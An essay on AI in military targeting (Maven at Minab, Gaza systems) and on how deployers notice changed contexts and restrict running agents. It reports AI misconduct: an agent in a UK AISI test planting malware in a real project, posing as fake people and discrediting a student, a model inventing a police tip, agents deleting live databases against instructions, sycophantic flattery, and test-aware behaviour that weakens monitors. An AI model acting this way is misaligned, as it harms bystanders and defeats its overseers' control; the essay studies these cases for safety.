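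By October, people involved in the military's internal review were giving Bloomberg a different account. According to EconoTimes's summary, they said that Maven took in the old record and recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that the unpublished inquiry lists overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery.

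These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People failed to correct the record, and no known evidence suggests that Maven misread an image or invented a target. But the software carried an old label into a new list, and staff who trusted the list had less reason to look at the building again. Petraeus, the former commander in Afghanistan, said in October that, in his own assessment, a human had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but that doesn't establish how much was left for that person to decide.

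Old data could have caused the same disaster without any AI. In May 1999, an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had picked the wrong building, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its former address. But planners in 1999 handled far fewer targets. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a force that attacks ten targets a day will make such a mistake about every three months, and a force that attacks 1,000 a day will make about one a day.

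It is also hard to say whether the missing specialists would have saved the school. The Daily Herald reported that one former Pentagon official called the strike a natural result of the cuts. The specialists might have searched for the site by name and found its website within minutes, or they might never have reached it on a list of 1,000. Unlike the other reviewers, they would at least have had a source of information that did not depend on the intelligence agency's database.

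### What changed after the strike

The inquiry's slow progress has limited what anyone could learn from it. The military normally studies a strike in three stages, ending with a thorough review of all the imagery and intelligence. CNN reported that by early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab. An independent investigation had sent its findings to Central Command in April. CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could see what people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used those accounts to avoid similar mistakes. An American official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further study.

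In May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was coming to an end, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, Democratic senators asked for its findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no release date.

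Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, describes stricter checks on planned targets before commanders authorise a strike, and more use of public information to check for civilians nearby. Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office also made dozens of changes to the Maven software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

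None of the reported changes removed a permission from Maven or the officers who use it, and Central Command expanded its use of AI. In Afghanistan, by contrast, commanders responded to civilian deaths by forbidding certain strikes. Petraeus's directive would have required an officer approving the Minab strike to look for civilians as well as confirm a label.

Still, a ban on some class of strike might have missed the cause. Central Command's changes address it directly, because comparing old and new satellite images would probably have revealed the wall and the playground. The changes are weaker on what happens after a flag appears. The analyst's 2019 note was also a flag, and it failed because it reached nobody with the duty and the power to act on it. Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases itself. It would be safer to remove a target from the list whenever its evidence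 is older than a set limit or a flag is unresolved, until a named person clears it.

### The Pentagon's case for better data and speed

The United States has argued for years that AI can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it said AI could make commanders more aware of civilians near a target, estimate a weapon's effects more accurately, and reduce the need to fire quickly in self-defence. In 2022, Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* on Afghanistan, and Andrew Ilachinski proposed using AI to spot civilians who enter the area shortly before a strike, to recognise protected symbols, and to warn when a scene has changed since someone last estimated the likely harm.

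The last of these is very close to what was missing at Minab. A program can compare thousands of sites with new images every week, which no staff of analysts could do by hand. The critics' best example therefore also supports the other side, and The Decoder reports that some experts draw this conclusion.

Whether faster targeting protects anyone depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Suppose software cuts the work on a target from four hours to ten minutes. A staff that once handled ten targets a day could keep to ten and spend most of the remaining time looking for civilians, or it could handle 240 and check each one less. Cooper described the Iran campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which suggests that much of the time saved went into hitting more targets. Hitting many targets at once can have humanitarian value if it ends a war sooner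 or destroys missiles before they are launched at a city. That benefit is hard to measure, and it has to be large to make up for a mistake like Minab.

### Looser limits in Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza is the other major case of software recommending targets on a large scale, and reports describe changes in the limits on civilian harm as well as in the tools. Hamas and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took some 250 hostages. That afternoon, according to a *New York Times* investigation published in December 2024, the Israeli military authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike on a militant or military site. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could usually strike only if they expected no civilians to be hurt. They were sometimes allowed to risk five civilian lives, and rarely ten or more.

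Israeli forces already had software that proposed targets. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that such technology had raised output from about 50 Gaza targets a year to 100 a day. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call described another system, Lavender, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army let officers rely on its lists after a check of a few hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the person was a man. Two said that in the first weeks of the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

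The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm it is lawful. It acknowledged to the *Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law and that the conflict was hardly comparable to others.

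If the officers' figures are right, the new limits greatly increased the harm done by each of the software's errors. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes, each aimed at one person, and 10 of them target the wrong person. Each of those 10 strikes kills the person wrongly targeted and everyone whose death the rule accepted as incidental harm.

| Bystanders killed per strike | Civilians killed in the 10 mistaken strikes | Bystanders killed in the 90 correct strikes |
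|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 450 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,800 |

The error rate is the same in every row, yet the deaths from error rise 21-fold. These figures don't measure the real toll, because the averages are invented and a limit of 20 does not mean that 20 people die each time, but they show that the value of checking a name depends on the rule in force. In the review formula, L has gone up, which would justify spending longer on each name, but the officers described spending less.

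The table also implies that more accurate software alone would prevent few civilian deaths. Halving the error rate in the bottom row, with the number of strikes unchanged, saves only the five people who would have been wrongly chosen. The bystanders still die because the army strikes five militants instead. Greater accuracy saves many more people if the army cancels those five strikes, and a lower limit on civilian deaths saves even more. In Gaza, the limit therefore probably mattered more than the quality of the recommendations, though the software also mattered because it supplied enough targets for the limit to apply thousands of times.

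Defenders of the change can answer that the context had shifted for Israel too. It faced an enemy that had just carried out a massacre and was operating among civilians, often from tunnels, so each strike might bring a larger military advantage. Under the rule of proportionality, that can make more incidental harm lawful. But a one-in-ten chance that the target is not a militant reduces the expected advantage of every strike, and a fixed allowance for each junior fighter is the same whoever that fighter is. The *Times* reported that the army tightened the limits from November 2023. By late January, officers needed special permission for almost all deadly strikes except those on the most senior commanders.

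### What the rules require when conditions change

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

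Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from what officials considered when they approved it. A change in any of these except the algorithms is a change of context. Engineers must also retest a system after changes to it, including those that come from machine learning.

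Maven falls outside that review because it recommends targets and does not fire. If the Pentagon fitted the same software to a drone that attacked whatever the software selected, senior officials would have to approve the combination and reconsider it for a new kind of war. They have no such duty while an officer approves each strike, however little time the officer has. According to reports, Maven's workload, targets and theatre all changed in February 2026, and the number of civilian-harm specialists had fallen. Reviewers at that point could have asked how old the records were and who was checking them, though they might not have found one wrong label among thousands.

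The December 2023 instruction covers civilian harm whatever tool contributed to it. Under the Pentagon's procedures, the military begins an assessment once investigators make an initial finding that its forces may be responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The assessment happens only after an incident, and it depends on the staff who carry it out. According to Turse's sources, the center that Congress created for this work might not investigate Minab.

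Since 2023, the Pentagon's manual on the law of war has required attackers to presume that a person or building is civilian unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. In Minab, the available information did indicate one. The presumption gives people much less protection when a record is wrong than when it is blank, unless commanders also take seriously their duty to verify the target.

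As Congress works on the defence bill for fiscal 2027, senators are trying to set firmer limits on how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but important gaps remain in the protection of civilians, according to *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026). One proposal, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of March 2026, would bar the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without a person's authorisation. This would restrict a future Patriot or an armed drone, but it would not have applied at Minab, where by every account so far a person authorised the strike. A law that covered Maven would have to apply to software that only makes recommendations, and to require a new review when the number of targets rises sharply or the people who check them leave.

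## How can a deployer tell that the context has changed?

An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the building in Minab had changed, yet it was on a list of targets seven years later. Nobody had connected the change to the judgement it undermined. A deployer has to notice changes and work out which of its earlier judgements they affect. It can check whether its original reasons still hold, monitor the system's inputs, count the harm, follow events outside the organisation and listen to the people affected.

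### Checking the reasons for the permission

Makers of self-driving cars have the most formal way of recording why a machine may act alone. A car's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, might be mapped streets in one city, below a set speed, in nothing worse than light rain. Its safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe, applies only under those conditions. The car can measure many of them, so it can pull over when the rain gets too heavy.

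A self-driving car's safety case goes out of date as roads, traffic and software change, so engineers attach a measurement to each important claim in it. If the case depends on the car detecting cyclists from 50 metres away, the company records the distance at which the car first detects each cyclist, and reviews the case if that distance falls.

The server agent cannot check most of the facts its permission depends on, because they are recorded in contracts and staff rotas. The hosting company would need to keep a list like this one.

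| Assumption | Where to check | Sign that it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| A needless restart takes a marketing site offline for four minutes at most | New client contracts | A hospital signs up |
| An engineer can stop the agent at any hour | The night rota | A shift has no name against it |
| Only company staff can send the agent text | The list of connected tools | Somebody connects the support inbox |
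| Fewer than one restart in 1,000 is needless | A monthly sample that an engineer checks by hand | The sample contains too many errors to be chance |

The list's usefulness depends on when it is checked. If managers review it every 90 days and the hospital contract starts on a random day, the agent will work under the old permission for an average of 45 days before the next review. Requiring the agent's owner to check the list before sales staff can put a new client on those servers eliminates this delay and takes a few minutes per contract.

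An assumption is harder to track when the people who hold it don't recognize it as one, because they rarely write it down. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several of them a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network, but in one run it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project that belonged to strangers, and it used fake identities to press them to accept the code. AISI had not told the models to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said afterwards that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended, needed such an instruction.

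A written assumption can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. Each time, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August. A small program inside each exercise that tried to open an outside web page every hour would probably have exposed the mistake on the first day.

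### Monitoring inputs for drift

A deployer can also compare the inputs the system receives now with those it received when managers granted the permission. One simple method is the population stability index, which lenders use to check whether today's applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit score.

1. Pick an input, such as processor load, and divide its range into bands.
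2. Record the share of readings in each band over a reference period. Call the share in band i pᵢ.
3. Record the share in each band this week, qᵢ.
4. Calculate

   index = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

5. Raise an alarm if the index passes a threshold. By convention, a value under 0.1 means little change and a value over 0.25 means a large one.

No term in the sum can be negative, so a rise in one band cannot cancel out a fall in another. The table applies the formula to invented readings.

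| Period | Low load | Medium load | High load | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 60% | 30% | 10% | n/a |
| After the company installs a virus scanner | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.30 |
| After the hospital moves in | 58% | 31% | 11% | 0.002 |

The virus scanner sets off the alarm even though it does not make a needless restart more harmful. The hospital's arrival barely changes the index. A more sophisticated test would not help, because the harm from a mistake is not one of its inputs. If the readings have the same distribution before and after the hospital arrives, a test that gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks will also raise an alarm in 5% of the weeks afterwards, which is no better than chance.

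Drift monitoring is still useful. It can reveal a broken sensor, a new kind of user or a task the system wasn't tested on, all of which may raise the error rate. The company could also give the monitor inputs that bear on the stakes, such as each client's industry or the names of the database tables. A new table called "allergies" would strongly suggest that the stakes had risen. But an employee would have to think of including that input in advance, and the list of assumptions has the same problem.

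Monitoring what a system does can catch things that its inputs do not show. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. The data was travelling through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. By the time the security team investigated, agents had already acted against real people. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

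### Counting harms and near misses

If a change of context makes a system more dangerous, the number of people it harms should eventually rise. This rise takes longer to detect when the harm is rare.

Take a system that performs 1,000 actions a day and does harm once in every 10,000. Its deployer should expect 10 harms in 100 days. If the context changes and the rate doubles, it should expect 20. Harms don't arrive at even intervals, so the deployer needs an alarm threshold that chance alone will seldom reach. If the harms are independent, the probability of exactly k of them when the deployer expects λ is

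P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

An alarm set at 16 harms over 100 days and 100,000 actions has about a 5% chance of going off falsely if the rate hasn't changed, and about an 84% chance of detecting a doubling. The deployer therefore has about a one in six chance of missing the doubling over that period. By the end of it, the system has harmed about 20 people, ten more than at the old rate. Checking the running total every day helps only a little, because at the doubled rate the sixteenth harm arrives around day 80 on average. The example also makes detection easier by assuming that the count began on the day the context changed.

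The test detects a bigger jump sooner. If the rate rises tenfold, the system causes one harm a day and the test reaches its threshold in about 16 days. Increases in rarer harms take much longer to detect, because the test needs about ten expected harms.

| Usual rate of harm | Time until the deployer expects ten harms, at 1,000 actions a day |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 days |
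| 1 in 100,000 | Nearly 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 27 years |

No deployer would wait 27 years, or for ten deaths, before reconsidering a permission, but an alarm at the first harm is a poor way to detect a change in the rate. If the usual rate is one in a million, the alarm would go off in about 10% of ordinary 100-day periods and in only 18% of such periods after the rate doubled. A single death is reason enough to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the rate has changed. For rare and grave harms, a deployer needs earlier signs.

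Near misses are one such sign, because they are more common than harms. If the system has 30 near misses for every harm, the deployer can expect ten near misses in little more than three days, and so can run the same test in that time instead of 100 days. The test works only if near misses and harms rise together. A count of needless restarts would fail because it would stay flat when the hospital moved in. Somebody must also take the near misses seriously, and the Army did not do this with Patriot's near misses in 1991.

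### Harm that nobody records

The arithmetic above assumes that the deployer hears about every harm. If it records only half of them, it should expect to record 5 in 100 days at the old rate and 10 after a doubling. An alarm set at 10 recorded harms would then catch the doubling only 54% of the time. If the recorded share halves when the rate doubles, the expected count stays the same. That could easily happen at an organisation that gives a system more work while cutting the staff who look into complaints.

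American forces in Afghanistan had no reliable civilian-casualty figures until 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis. To get them, the military had to create reporting procedures, policies and a dedicated staff, and even then the reports took time to become consistent. The commanders who issued the directives of 2007 and 2008 therefore had no sound way to measure whether those directives were working. In Iraq, headquarters tracked civilian casualties only in periods when the subject was attracting attention, so the figures reflect the level of concern as much as the level of harm. The same review could find no Defense Department assessment of civilian casualties for the 2003 invasion.

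It recommended keeping the procedures for counting "on the shelf" so that the next operation could use them from the start. This is good advice for anyone deploying an AI agent, because a company that begins counting after its first scandal has no earlier count to compare with.

Later wars had better procedures, but gaps remained. Congress ordered an independent assessment from the RAND Corporation. In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) found that the military's records could be incomplete, and that forces could not always reconstruct what had happened in an operation. The military was especially likely to miss civilian harm in air campaigns, because it is hard to tell from above who was inside a building. Intelligence staff focused on the enemy, which left less capacity to understand where civilians were. The military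 also required stronger evidence than its stated standard before it accepted a casualty report.

Most of these weaknesses lower the count, especially in the operations that are hardest to observe, so a low count from an air campaign is poor evidence that the campaign is safe. Software deployers face a similar problem. A deployer will hear from auditors if its benefits agent wrongly pays a claim, but may never learn of a wrongful rejection if the claimant gives up.

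Even a good count of casualties does not show what caused them. McNerney and colleagues found that the military was assessing each casualty report but not necessarily learning from them, because investigators usually treated each incident separately. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis had earlier suggested a periodic "deep dive" into the causes, since the surroundings and the enemy's methods keep changing. The total can stay the same while casualties rise at checkpoints and fall in air strikes, as had happened in Afghanistan by 2010, and only someone who breaks down the figures will notice.

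### Watching outside events

The hospital contract was widely known within the hosting company before the agent worked on any hospital server. A deployer who watches for events like this can learn that the stakes have risen before any harm occurs, which is not possible with drift monitoring or a count of harms. These events include new clients and users, newly connected tools, new laws, the outbreak of a conflict, and the publication of a new way to attack the model.

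Accidents at other organisations can also be a sign that the context has changed. Anthropic disclosed three of its four cases on 30 July 2026, and AISI disclosed an incident on 4 August. From then on, anyone running hacking exercises had a reason to check whether their agents could reach the internet, even if their own logs looked normal.

Most news is irrelevant, but a deployer can still monitor it because there are far fewer events than agent actions. If 200 events a year could matter and two do, an employee who spots 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag about 22 a year. Only one in twelve of those flags will be right, but checking them all at half an hour each will take only 11 hours a year. The same false-alarm rate would be intolerable for a system that asked for approval 1,000 times a day.

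Gradual changes are harder to notice because no single event marks them. For example, reviewers may take on slightly more work each month, or office staff may slowly begin to use a scheduling assistant for decisions about sick leave. Even when there is a clear event, news of it may not reach the people responsible for the agent. The salesperson who signs the contract with the hospital may not know that the agent exists, and the engineer who owns the agent may never read contracts. A deployer can reduce this risk by making one person responsible for each assumption and telling the relevant departments who that person is.

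### Reports from the people affected

Deployers can learn from complaints how bad a mistake was as well as how often mistakes happen, and can discover harm they have no other way of observing. A nurse who loses access to the records will phone the hosting company, and its managers would learn more about the new stakes from that call than from a year of processor readings.

The American military has depended heavily on outside reports to identify civilian casualties. McNerney and colleagues cite a 2018 Joint Staff review, which found that outside reports were the source for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Defense Department identified from 2015 to 2017. Without them, it might have identified fewer than half as many. Campaign groups and other outsiders often counted far more casualties than the department did. Some of their reports will have been mistaken or blamed the wrong air force.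 But officials often dismissed reports as not credible without consulting enough outside sources, so the official totals were probably too low.

An outsider also helped to stop Mythos 5. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the proposed change contained a program for installing malware. The agent responded by commenting from a second fake account to discredit Demir. The maintainers did not accept the change.

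People can report a system to its deployer only if they know that an AI system is involved and who runs it. Demir could warn the maintainer but had no obvious way to warn AISI, since the agent was posing as a human and had hidden where it was connecting from. In another test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. An officer reading that tip would have had little reason to contact an AI company. Bot Mutiny reports that the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Requiring agents to identify their deployer would help in ordinary cases, but an agent that invents identities may well break that rule too.

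Reports also come too late to prevent the worst harms, and some harms are never reported. The parents in Minab, for example, could not have complained about a target list they did not know existed.

### Can the AI system notice for itself?

An agent is present for every action, and modern models can read a contract or recognise a hospital's database, so an agent could in principle notice changes of context that a drift monitor cannot. Claude Code already stops to ask more often on complex tasks, but complexity is a poor guide to the stakes. Restarting a server is no more complicated at a hospital than at a florist's, but a mistake at the hospital could do much more harm.

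The AISI incident was an unplanned test of this ability. The testers had let Mythos 5 attack freely because its targets were supposed to be simulated. When it turned to the real project, it could harm real people, so the reason for that freedom no longer applied. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

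In the run with the fake identities, the instructions mistakenly put the intended route into the network off limits. Mythos 5 tried the methods it was allowed to use and failed. It then found a machine in the exercise that was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and decided to upload malware there for the machine to download. It referred to the project's maintainers as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The run ended only when the agent used up its text allowance.

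In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether better information would have stopped the agent from submitting the malicious code. Like other agents on long tasks, Mythos 5 was working from a summary of what it had done so far. The researchers went back to the moment before the submission and added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the agent continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that it could not reach anyone.

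Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with 16 such additions. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model could draw the right conclusion from the information it had, but it did not act on that conclusion.

An explicit order worked much better than facts alone. When the researchers also added a section telling the agent not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is still far too high for an agent told not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such orders usually appear in the user's or deployer's instructions, where they might carry more weight than in a summary.

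Anthropic's own replays seem at first to contradict AISI's. When replays started early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them. This fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark into the model's earlier reasoning that real people could get hurt. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

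The late replays agree with AISI's experiment, which also began when the agent was about to act. The early replays differ from that experiment both in timing and in what was changed, because Anthropic put the worry into the model's own reasoning instead of adding facts to a summary. Nobody has separated the effects of these two differences. If timing is what matters, then before the agent settles on a plan, a deployer should raise the question of who could get hurt.

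Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, but they lack the information about its training needed to confirm this. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence.

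This also weakens monitors that read a model's reasoning. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Anthropic believes the filters on its public models would have caught the attack in AISI's test immediately. A filter that blocks all hacking can do this without determining whether the victim is real.

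Newer models did better in a second AISI experiment. It put eight models, OpenAI's GPT models and others from Anthropic, through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
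| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. A more capable model with the same attitude might have delivered one. Opus 5.5 has the same score but seems to have stopped for the right reason.

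Even that is uncertain, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in actual use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked treating the situation as a test to a choice it made, and complains that Anthropic does not report whether this made those choices better or worse. Until developers can answer that, a clean record in testing is weak evidence that an agent will recognise a change of context in use.

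Mythos 5's answers differed from its actions, which suggests a check that a deployer could try. At fixed points in a long task, the deployer could give the relevant facts to a separate copy of the model, with no task to finish, and ask it only who might be harmed. An employee would see the answer before the agent continued. The facts should come from the deployer's own records, because the working agent's summary may already be slanted to justify its actions. AISI did not test this as a safeguard, and a copy may miss the same things as the original. The copy would also need to be given the information about the hospital, so someone would still have to keep the list of assumptions up to date.

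## How can oversight be restored to AI systems already in use?

When the hosting company learns that its servers will hold patient records, the agent is already running and other clients depend on it. The company's managers could switch the agent off, but they would then need people to do its work that same night. They also have milder options, but whichever they choose, they must make sure the agent can no longer do what they have forbidden.

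### From caps to suspension

The table lists the main ways to restrict a running system, roughly from mildest to most drastic, using the server agent as the example.

| Restriction | Where it takes effect | How fast it acts | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on rate or value, such as two restarts an hour | A counter in the software that passes on the agent's commands | At once | Recovery from a large failure, when many servers need a restart |
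| Narrower permissions, such as no right to delete files | The agent's accounts on the servers | At once for new sessions, later for sessions already open | Any routine job that relied on the lost right |
| Approval for chosen actions | A gate that holds a command until an engineer answers | As soon as an engineer is on duty | Speed, especially at night |
| Limit on place or task, such as no hospital servers | Network rules, or a list of permitted servers | Minutes, if the company knows which servers are which | Service in the excluded area, which needs another solution |
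| Return to an earlier version | The system that installs or runs the model | Minutes to a day | Improvements and security fixes made since |
| Suspension | The running program, its credentials and its network connection | Seconds to stop, longer to clean up | Everything the agent did |

The order is approximate. Requiring approval amounts to suspension if nobody is on duty to give it, and a cap can be drastic in an emergency.

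A cap limits how much damage an agent can do before somebody notices. If people take T minutes to notice and stop it, and each wrong action costs L, a cap of k actions a minute limits the loss to

k × T × L

Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. An owner who needed two minutes to react would have been too late to save any of them. With a cap of ten deletions a minute, the agent would have deleted about 17 files in those 103 seconds.

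A deployer can base a cap on how often an AI system may act on the loss it could bear. Suppose a needless restart of a hospital server does $4,000 of harm, and the night engineer needs an hour to notice a malfunction. If the company can accept a loss of $8,000, the cap is two restarts an hour. But if a power cut then brings down ten servers, the last won't be restarted for four hours unless the engineer can lift the cap. A cap above zero also can't prevent an action that is disastrous the first time, such as deleting a database, which can take a single command.

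Limiting where an AI system operates or what it does suits a danger confined to one part of its work. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has used such limits several times. When it recalled its cars in 2026 over the risk from flooded roads, it had no permanent remedy ready. In the meantime, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April.

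Restoring an earlier version helps when a new version caused the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI says its staff changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the problem quickly, then began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. After a context shift, an older version is safer only if it lacks an ability that has become dangerous. Restoring last year's version of the server agent would not help the hospital, because that version would restart its servers just as readily.

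California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tried both a mild and a drastic restriction on Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV cut the number of driverless cars the company could run in San Francisco from 300 to 150, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). This should have halved the number of accidents without making any single journey safer.

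On 2 October, one of the remaining cars seriously injured a pedestrian. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately and indefinitely (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). Its reasons included Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, as CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reports. The department had in effect put a person back in charge of each car. Cruise stopped its driverless service in other states on 26 October. It never restarted the service in California, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. The suspension prevented the accident from happening again, but the public also lost any benefits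 the service might have brought.

### Limits outside the model

An instruction such as "delete nothing" becomes part of the text that the model reads. The model will usually comply, but it may misjudge the situation, lose the instruction when software shortens a long history, or follow an attacker's hidden text instead. By contrast, if the agent's credentials do not give it the right to delete, the database rejects any delete command from the agent, whatever the model has read or concluded.

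In AISI's small experiment, an explicit order failed to stop Mythos 5 in 12% of samples. If an agent would otherwise attempt 50 harmful deletions a year, an order with the same failure rate would fail to prevent six of them.

After Replit's agent deleted a live database against instructions in July 2025, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not act. None of these changes relies on the agent to follow an order, and the third lets a user approve a plan before the agent acts.

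Amazon similarly introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an incident in its cloud division in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem, and that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate an environment. A service that shows customers their costs was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon introduced the reviews even though it blamed the engineer's misconfigured access rights and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

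Amazon's explanation is partly right, since Kiro could delete only what the engineer's account could delete. But an engineer with the same excessive permissions might have hesitated before deleting a working environment. Permissions that were tolerable for a cautious person became more dangerous once an agent inherited them, so the context had changed even though nobody had changed the access rules.

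In March 2026, the newspaper reported that Amazon's retail division had called engineers together after a series of outages, some of them linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI had written none of the faulty code. The report is weak evidence that the earlier problem had recurred, because it concerned a different division and different circumstances.

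PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a similar accident in April 2026. An agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, wiped the company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had been working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete stored data. The backups were kept with the data, so one command deleted both.

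In July, a Claude Opus 5 agent mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data.

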